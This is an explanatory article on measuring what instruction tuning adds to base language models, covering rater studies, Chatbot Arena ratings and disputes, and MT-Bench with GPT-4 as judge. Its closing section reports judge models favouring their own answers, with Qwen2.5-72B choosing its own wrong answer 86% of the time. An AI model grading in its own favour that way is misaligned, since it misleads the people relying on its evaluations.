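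Ouyang and colleagues argue that public datasets favour tasks that a program can score easily, though such tasks made up little of what customers wanted, and that these datasets lack the variety of real requests.

InstructGPT may also have beaten the FLAN and T0 models partly because it trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. All 31,000 prompts for its reinforcement learning came from customers. The SFT model had less of this advantage, because contractors wrote about 11,300 of its 12,700 training prompts.

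*Self-Instruct* (2022) supports the finding with prompts from a different source. The researchers wrote 252 instructions on subjects such as email, social media and programming, and rated the answers themselves on a four-level scale. Plain GPT-3 was largely unable to respond. Tuning it on T0 data helped, but a version tuned on instructions GPT-3 had generated did much better. That version's share of acceptable answers came within five percentage points of an early InstructGPT model's.

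A base model can also lose marks for what it writes after a good answer. The rating scale put relevant answers with significant errors at the third level, and the example was a valid GPT-3 answer followed by unrelated text. A tester could remove this fault by cutting the text off where the valid answer ends.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compared many public training sets on the same base model, LLaMA-13B. Tuning on a later version of FLAN raised its zero-shot MMLU score from 42.3 to 50.6, and tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, raised it to 49.3. Despite these similar scores, when GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to open-ended requests with those of an OpenAI model, the FLAN version won 3.2% of the time and the ShareGPT version 70.5%. Some of this difference may come from the length and variety of the answers, which correlated closely with the win rate.

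However, raters can prefer a model that gets the task right less often. In the same paper, 18 researchers and students judged which answer was more helpful and whether each was acceptable, meaning it met the request without significant errors or repetition. They preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT output to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written datasets, but the larger model gave acceptable answers more often.

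### Why base models dropped out of rater studies

Askell and colleagues ran an early chat comparison in which workers talked to an assistant and chose between two answers at each turn. The main models in the roughly 6,000 comparisons received a prompt with 14 example conversations. No unprompted base model was included, because it would probably not have kept to the dialogue format or marked where its answer ended.

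One comparison had workers choose between answers from base models with this prompt and answers from tuned copies. The copies were tuned by *context distillation*, which trains a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gives with it. Workers preferred the prompted base model about 53% of the time. This near tie is unsurprising because the tuning was only meant to reproduce the effect of the prompt, but it shows that a base model with a good prompt can compete with a tuned model in raters' judgments.

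The workers' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the similar ratings to the workers' limited training and incentive to finish quickly.

Later developers mostly compared finished chat models with each other. *Llama 2* compared its chat models with others, such as ChatGPT and Vicuna, using about 4,000 prompts and three raters per prompt. Its largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and raters judged only the last answer in a conversation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compared Meta's next large chat model with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These studies help a developer compare its model with competitors, but they cannot measure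 what tuning added.

Some researchers leave base models out because their answers are hard to interpret. *How Far Can Camels Go?* excluded plain LLaMA from its open-ended tests because it lacked the ability to follow instructions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested base models on multiple-choice questions about values, but the models favoured the first option on at least 94.9% of questions in every set, so the researchers reasonably did not treat the answers as an expression of values.

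### Recent studies that kept a base model

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared four-line poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two tuned versions. Online raters made 720 comparisons, judging originality, pleasantness or overall preference in separate tasks. For each of four topics, the raters' choices determined the best of 15 poems, five from each model.

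The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics. If the models had been equally good, this would have happened only about 1% of the time. It never won for pleasantness and won once for preference, though its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08). The preference results alone would not have shown the base model's main strength.

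West and Potts kept generating text until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model. Raters did not see the failed attempts, so the comparison left out some of the base model's usual weaknesses. The result measures the quality of poems that met the format, on four topics, and gives little evidence of how often a user would get such a poem.

In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models, including base versions of DeepSeek V3 and a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, 236 open questions about language, logic and literature, without solved examples. One question asks what a speaker means by "Drop the lore man" after someone offers a long backstory. Full credit requires both possible meanings, a request to tell the story and a request to skip it. Six experts scored each answer from 0 to 2 against an ideal answer.

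The base models earned almost no credit, and their tuned counterparts did much better. Foster and colleagues suggest both that tuning makes linguistic knowledge usable and that it adds linguistic skills piece by piece. The first explanation has better support. The study had no equivalent of GPT-3 with a prefix, so it cannot distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that has it but does not answer the question. Foster and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models recognised grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered questions about them.

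### Whose preferences count

Several groups besides the raters influence a preference score. In the InstructGPT study, OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. InstructGPT's answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging was partly a side effect of their telling raters to reward humility. GPT-3's answer, which called the pumpkin a strong magnet, was worse.

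OpenAI's customers shaped the results through the prompts they sent. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks. Customers' interests can also differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

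People may also give similar reasons for their choices but weigh them differently. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 21 categories covered more than 90% of the reasons 50 online raters had for preferring one chatbot answer to another. These categories make preferences easier to describe but don't settle how much a rater should favor, say, brevity over detail. Averaging raters' choices can also hide a minority's view. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately.

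They do not claim that their contractors, researchers or customers were the right people to ask. They say they wanted to show that the method could align a model with a specific group for a specific use. They argue that no single model can satisfy everyone's preferences, and propose models that different groups could adapt to their own values. But they add that a model adapted to one group could still affect everyone else, so someone would have to decide whose preferences to use.

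## Public votes between anonymous models

On Chatbot Arena, a free public website now called Arena, the person who writes a request also chooses the better answer, whereas OpenAI's contractors judged answers to requests that other people had written. LMSYS, the research group behind Vicuna, opened the site in April 2023, and AI companies soon began citing its rankings when they launched new models.

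### How a battle works

A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can vote immediately or keep chatting with both. The models' names appear after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced the site. The site asks for a choice rather than a score because it would be hard to get so many strangers to use one scale consistently, according to *Chatbot Arena* by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024). Voters who can't decide may choose "tie" or "both are bad".

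Someone who knows which model is which might vote for a favourite company, so the site discards conversations that name a model or its maker. Since July 2025, a language model has also screened out prompts such as "What is your name?", according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The site limits how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes.

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and the average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most votes concern a single answer. On 22 November 2026, the main text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

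The gap between two models depends on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations, which both models could handle.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of battles again, without seeing the models' names. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes over each battle. They agreed with the original voters on 73% to 83% of battles, and with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. These errors favoured the weaker model, Llama-2-13B, in its sampled battles with GPT-4-Turbo. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81% of them, while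 the two students preferred it in 89% and 87%.

### Turning votes into ratings

A simple win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating *R* and predicts the result of a battle from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the curve that InstructGPT's reward model uses, in different units. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A computer finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models never faced each other, as long as battles with other models connect them. This works only if a model A that beats model B will usually also beat the models that B beats.

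Until December 2023, the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game:

new R_A = R_A + K (result − predicted result)

The constant *K* controls how far one game can move a rating, and recent games count for more than old ones. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a downloaded language model stays the same, so the order of its battles shouldn't matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update on the rating system, reports that switching to Bradley-Terry hardly changed the ranking but gave more accurate margins of error.

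### LLaMA-13B against its tuned versions

In its first months, the site ranked a base model, LLaMA-13B, alongside several chat models built on it. The ratings and MMLU scores below come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which used 42,000 votes cast up to June 2023. The win rates are calculated with the formula.

| Model | Arena rating | Predicted win rate against LLaMA-13B | MMLU |
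|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (base) | 826 | – | 47.0 |
| Alpaca-13B | 930 | 64.5% | 48.1 |
| Koala-13B | 992 | 72% | 44.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1061 | 79% | 52.1 |

Alpaca, which Stanford researchers tuned on examples of instructions and answers, leads LLaMA by 104 points. The formula therefore gives Alpaca a predicted win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−104/400)), or 64.5%. On MMLU, Alpaca leads by only 1.1 points, a difference small enough to come from the order of the answer options.

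Koala is a clearer example of preference and knowledge scores moving in opposite directions. It scored 2.3 points lower than its base model on MMLU, yet its rating implies that voters would choose it over that model almost three times out of four. Vicuna improved on both measures, so a ranking by MMLU alone would put Koala last.

The win rates are predicted from battles against every opponent, so a direct count of Alpaca's battles with LLaMA could give a different result. They also depend on when LMSYS calculated them. After the first week and 4,700 votes, Alpaca led LLaMA by 76 points, which implies a 61% win rate. LLaMA's rating was 932 at that point. It later fell to 826, probably because much stronger models such as GPT-4 had joined. For this reason, only rating differences within the same table are meaningful.

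Alpaca's predicted win rate of 64.5% is well below the 85% that InstructGPT achieved against GPT-3 without a prefix. The models, prompts and raters all differed, and counting ties as half a win moves every win rate towards 50%.

In November 2026, LLaMA-13B ranked 426th of the 427 models on Arena's list, just above a small tuned model from Stability AI. Vicuna-13B was 393rd, Koala 415th and Alpaca 416th, so the four models have kept their 2023 order. LLaMA appears to be the only base model left, and newer families such as Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 are listed only in tuned versions. Arena therefore provides no direct evidence of how large the gap is between current base models and their tuned versions.

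### Correcting for length and formatting

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or neatly laid out, even if its content is no better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe *style control*, a way of estimating this effect and removing it from the ratings. They add four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With *s* as a model's strength in the units of the reward formula, the prediction becomes

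P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + … + g₄z₄))

Each *z* measures how far the two answers differ on one feature, and each *g* measures how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, *z* starts from the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The computer estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together, so if longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length term accounts for that advantage.

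Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena later tried controlling for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer too. It also publishes a ranking without style control.

The correction relies on patterns in existing votes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can remove too much. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and often better, so some of that quality may be counted as an effect of length. Li and colleagues propose randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

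Applying style control to a matched pair would be harder still. Tuning teaches a model to use lists and stop at a sensible length, so correcting for style would hide some of the difference under study. The style effects also come almost entirely from battles between chat models. An extra 200 tokens may be useful detail from a chat model but a string of invented questions from a base model.

Arena used the same technique for two biases in May 2026, adding a term for each to the calculation. In March, it had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models partway through the conversation. Votes in these battles favored the model on the left, and also favored models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. The second bias may arise because a model continues more smoothly from text like its own, or because those users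 already liked that company's models.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement, which the software developer and blogger Willison reproduced, cited a rating of 1417 on the site for an "experimental chat version" that was different from the one people could download.

The site's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. They said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and they promised to tighten their rules. In the published battles, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site added it, as Tech Edition's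 *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports.

Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the rules did not explicitly forbid customised models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the released version ranked lower because Meta had not tuned it for the site.

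The released model was not especially weak by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, on an index that combines many capability tests. The experimental version may also have been more capable, and nobody can rule that out without its scores on fixed tests. But Meta says it tuned that version for conversation, and the tuning seems to have raised its rank by dozens of places.

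Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that previews a model on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test it again.

### The *Leaderboard Illusion* dispute

Later the same month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the site's practices favoured a few large companies. They examined records of about two million battles and 243 models. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the site.

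Singh and colleagues complained mainly that companies could test many unnamed versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. They counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. To demonstrate this, they entered the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

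Arena replied that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a company can still choose the result that noise favoured, which was the complaint. The size of the gain matters more. Singh and colleagues simulated it and give two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that any such figure depends on how widely the simulated models vary, which the researchers had chosen. It put the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

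A rough calculation supports Arena on the effect of luck. The ratings in Cohere's test had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If a company entered 27 identical models with margins of that size, the best would be rated about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 53% of battles against an equal. An error of that size could change the order at the top of the ranking, where the first 15 models were within 34 points of each other in November 2026, but it is too small to explain Alpaca's 104-point lead over LLaMA.

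The part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions remains when people cast new votes. Cohere also entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in its own tests, and they scored 1059 and 1097. Arena thinks it is good if private testing helps a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the company will find the version that suits Arena's voters rather than the one that is best in general, and Maverick lends some support to this worry.

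The two sides also appeared to disagree about the share of battles that went to open models, but their totals were close. Arena gave its own figure as 40.9% and attributed a figure of 8.8% to the paper. The paper's actual figure of 8.9% covers only models with fully open code and data. The paper lists another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, which brings its total to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues also tuned three copies of one 7-billion-parameter base model for the same number of steps, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

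| Share of Arena examples in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU scores barely changed. Differences in pretraining cannot explain this, because all three copies came from the same base model. Arena correctly pointed out that ArenaHard uses a judge model instead of human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on the live site. Still, the result fits the comparison of FLAN and ShareGPT, in which the choice of tuning examples also changed the win rate far more than the MMLU score.

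Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site had officially retired only 47. Old ratings can become misleading because the prompts change. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. LLaMA-13B's rating probably reflects what English-speaking enthusiasts were asking in 2023.

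Some of the rules changed after the dispute. Since June 2025, the site has kept a public list of retired models, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Companies may still test several versions in private.

### Adding factual accuracy

In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena takes a random sample of battles and breaks each answer into individual claims. It keeps claims that can be verified on the web, such as the age of the US president, and drops opinions, such as whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims whose accuracy it has already established.

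The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes claims and they are mostly true, the result is a tie. If they are mostly false, the answer without claims wins. Arena then looks for the ratings that best fit both kinds of result by minimising

(1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factual comparisons

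The default weight *w* is 25%. At 0%, the ranking depends only on votes, and at 100%, only on facts.

Arena has checked more than two million claims this way, from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 battles between models with web search. In the text battles, answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of claims were true. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. Claude and Gemini models generally fell or stayed level, while GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply.

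Across models, preference and factual accuracy were positively but weakly correlated. Arena gives two reasons why they can diverge. Voters dislike it when a model declines to answer, even though it then makes no false claims. A long answer full of facts may look thorough and win the vote even though it contains more errors.

Voters may still care about truth despite the weak correlation. Most claims were true, so voters often had to choose between two largely accurate answers, and errors are hard to notice when people ask about subjects they don't know. The graduate students who agreed more with each other than with the public had looked things up first. A vote records how good an answer seemed to the person who asked, which is useful but doesn't replace checking whether the answer was right.

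The factual score averages over claims, so an answer with one true statement scores higher than an answer with nine true statements and one false one, even if the second is far more useful. A trivial error counts as much as a dangerous one. The score would also do little to separate a base model from a chat model. If LLaMA replied to a question with three more questions, it would make no claims and tie with a correct answer, and only the human votes would count against it.

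### What votes and fixed tests reveal about a matched pair

A live vote can show whether people prefer the chat model on their own requests, and roughly how often. It also covers qualities that nobody thought to put in a test. Its prompts are harder to prepare for than the questions in a published exam, although 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received through the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

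Votes can also compare different ways of tuning one base model. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct and Olmo 3.1 32B Think have the same base, but in November 2026 the Instruct version ranked 257th and the Think version ranked 312th, despite the Think version's high MATH score. Arena has since started to measure what happens in longer sessions where models carry out tasks, which a vote on one answer can miss.

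A fixed test can show how tuning changed a particular ability. It gives both models the same questions, has known answers and can be rerun years later on any model someone has kept. Voters could not have noticed that Koala did slightly worse than LLaMA on academic questions, because they saw different prompts and rarely knew the answers. With solved examples in the prompt, a fixed test can also help separate the knowledge in a base model from the answers it gives a user.

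Arena's votes show that people preferred Alpaca's answers to LLaMA-13B's, but not whether LLaMA lacked the knowledge or only needed a better prompt. Arena could test this by entering LLaMA twice, once with only the visitor's prompt and once with a few example conversations added before the prompt. The difference between the two ratings would show how much of Alpaca's lead a better prompt could remove.

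## Fixed questions graded by a language model: MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

Arena needs thousands of volunteers, and two models on the site rarely answer the same prompts. An easier way to compare open-ended answers is to give every model the same questions and have a strong language model grade the replies. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench this way in 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge, and used it to score two base models. AlpacaEval, from the same year, uses a judge model to compare each model's answers with those of one fixed reference model.

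### Two turns per question

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and favoured hard ones that would tell good models apart. Each question has two turns. In one question, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, the model has to find f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and then solve f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, a model that answers the first turn correctly already has one solution for the second.

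A poor first reply can lower a model's score on both turns, because the second reply has to build on it. This probably hurts base models more than chat models. A base model that answers the first turn with invented questions has a confusing text to continue in the second turn.

GPT-4 grades the replies in one of two ways. In *single-answer grading*, it reads one model's conversation, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. A model's MT-Bench score is the average over all 160 turns. In *pairwise comparison*, GPT-4 reads two models' conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. For ten models, single-answer grading takes ten sets of grades, while comparing every pair takes 45 sets of comparisons. However, single-answer scores may shift if the judge model changes.

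Both grading prompts list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors for GPT-4 to consider. The pairwise prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers. The single-answer prompt has no instruction about length, although a long answer can more easily show depth and detail.

When Zheng and colleagues put the two turns in separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes attributed one model's earlier answer to the other while grading the second turn. In one case, the user asked for a concrete plan for "your second example". One model's second example was a painting by Dalí and the other's was the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 marked down the Dalí plan for not being about the *Mona Lisa*. Showing GPT-4 both conversations in full made such mistakes much rarer.

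### What tuning did to the scores

The table lists the single-answer scores alongside results from two fixed tests. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, and the table shows the share of questions each model got right. LLaMA is the base model for every Alpaca and Vicuna model of the same size.

| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 2.74 | 35.2 | 0.22 |
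| Alpaca-7B | 4.54 | 40.1 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 5.95 | 37.3 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna-7B (first turns only) | 6.04 | 44.1 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna-7B (full set) | 6.00 | 47.1 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-13B (base) | 2.61 | 47.0 | 0.26 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 48.1 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna-13B (full set) | 6.39 | 52.1 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4 | – |

Tuning LLaMA-13B into Vicuna-13B closed 13% of the gap to GPT-4 on MMLU and 59% of the gap on MT-Bench. Greater knowledge did not raise the base models' MT-Bench scores. LLaMA-13B beat LLaMA-7B by almost 12 points on MMLU but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench. The larger Alpaca also did no better on MT-Bench than the smaller one.

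Vicuna-7B (selected) shows most clearly that MT-Bench and MMLU scores can improve separately. To train it, Zheng and colleagues took conversations with at least three turns written by GPT-4, sorted them into about 3,000 groups and kept the most typical one from each. Training on this small set more than doubled LLaMA-7B's MT-Bench score but changed its MMLU score little. Training on the full set, which had 77 times as many tokens, added another 9.8 points on MMLU but only 0.05 on MT-Bench.

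Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, without adding much to its MMLU score. "Style" may be too narrow, because using the previous turn to carry out a new instruction is also a skill. But the form of the training answers mattered. The Alpaca data contained about as many tokens as the selected conversations, and Alpaca-7B gained more than twice as much on MMLU as the model trained on those conversations, yet it scored 1.4 points lower on MT-Bench. Alpaca's training examples had a single turn, with answers averaging 65 tokens, while the selected conversations averaged four turns, with answers averaging 343 tokens.

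The gap between base and chat model also varied by subject. Against the other models in the test, LLaMA-13B won 15.1% of writing comparisons and Vicuna-13B won 39.7%. In science the figures were 6.8% and 47.0%, and in coding 2.1% and 36.9%. LLaMA-13B may have done best at writing and roleplay because pretraining text contains so many stories and articles. It did far worse than Vicuna-13B in science even though it was only five points behind on MMLU, where it had solved examples to imitate and didn't have to write an explanation. Zheng and colleagues give no MT-Bench score for LLaMA with example conversations in the prompt, though such examples can help a base model considerably.

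### Does GPT-4 agree with people?

These scores are useful as a measure of preference only if GPT-4's judgments match people's. To check, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes on answers from six models, including LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B. On first-turn answers, GPT-4's judgments matched a human voter's 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time.

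Both figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With these included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random choices among the three outcomes would agree 33% of the time. The exclusions removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, and those were probably the hardest ones.

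The 85% does not mean that GPT-4 judges better than a person, because any judge that usually sides with the majority will agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues compared the majority's choice with individual votes and found 90% agreement, which is the most that GPT-4 could have achieved.

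When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the voters had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of something false. In the Federal Reserve dialogue, GPT-4 described Vicuna's answer as accurate, even though the answer reversed the effect on interest rates.

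GPT-4 and human voters agreed more often when the models were further apart, from about 70% of the time for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. LLaMA-13B was by far the weakest of the models whose results Zheng and colleagues break down by category, so comparing it with a chat model is close to the best case for using GPT-4 in place of human voters. On 3,000 votes from Arena, which also covered LLaMA and its tuned versions, GPT-4 and the public agreed 87% of the time when neither declared a tie.

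A judge model also has to follow instructions. When Vicuna-13B was the judge, 22.5% to 78.8% of its verdicts were unusable, depending on the prompt. It would write that answer A was better instead of giving the required code. After Zheng and colleagues trained it on 20,000 Arena votes to choose among three labels, it agreed with voters 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, almost as often as GPT-4.

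### The order of the answers

Zheng and colleagues tested the judges for *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then showed each judge the two similar answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
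| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

This test was deliberately difficult, and people could not always tell the answers apart either. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, its verdict stayed the same in 98.8% of cases after the answers were swapped. Position bias is therefore a much smaller problem when comparing a base model with a good chat model than when ranking similar chat models.

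The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. In a large test, randomizing the order of the answers is cheaper and evens out the bias on average. Zheng and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgments. Its consistency rose to 77.5%, but the longer prompts cost four times as much and did not improve its agreement with people.

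Newer models still have this problem. *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (Couch, 2025) reports a small test in which each of the three models chose the first answer about 75% of the time. Google still warned in its October 2026 guidance that judge models can react to a change of order, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

### Length and layout

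*Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals. For example, one answer explained that cells copy DNA into RNA and use RNA to make proteins, and the padded version made both points twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

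The test covers only obvious padding. A judge is more likely to wrongly favor a long answer if the extra material is real but unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues offered no remedy beyond the instruction in the pairwise prompt to ignore length.

People prefer longer answers too, so a judge's preference for length should be compared with theirs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, compared twelve judges with human annotators. Depending on the group of comparisons, the annotators preferred the longer answer between 51% and 77% of the time, and between five and all twelve of the judges favoured length more than the annotators did.

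Layout can also change a verdict. Researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reversed 39.4% of its choices after they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). It reversed 36.6% after they changed the length of answers. Tuned models learn to write lists and detailed answers, so a judge that scores such answers higher may exaggerate a chat model's improvement over its base.

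### Mistakes in mathematics

GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. In one example, a shopper buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 found the correct total of $280 when asked directly. When judging answers of $115 and $295, it made an arithmetic mistake and marked $295 as correct.

To measure how often GPT-4 accepts wrong answers when grading mathematics, Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six. Having it solve the problem without seeing either answer, then grade with that solution as a reference, worked best and reduced them to three.

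In another example, GPT-4 chose the wrong answer despite instructions to solve the problem independently first. The problem was to find how many integers *x* satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One model correctly answered 19 without showing any working. The other worked through the cases and found the right range, but miscounted the integers in it as 20. GPT-4 copied the second model's working, including the miscount. A judge like this can reward a chat model for showing its working even when the base model's unexplained answer is correct.

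### Do judges favour their own answers?

Zheng and colleagues also looked for *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it was the judge than when humans voted, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the judges also favoured some other models and the data were limited, the researchers drew no conclusion about self-preference and proposed no remedy.

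Language models may favor their own answers because they recognize them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other writers' text better than chance. It also reports that models preferred their own answers more strongly as fine-tuning made them better at recognizing their own text.

But a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations by using mathematics, knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers. They had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven other models. On 500 mathematics problems, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right about 97% of the time. But when its own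 answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because the judge's own answer was seldom wrong. Suppose that in 100 comparisons where only one answer is correct, the judge's own answer is correct in 96. If the judge picks its own answer in all 96 and in three or four of the others, nearly all its votes for itself are justified, even though it almost always picks its own answer when that answer is wrong. Across the models tested, stronger judges were more likely to choose their own wrong answers, particularly in mathematics and on knowledge questions. Judges did this less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

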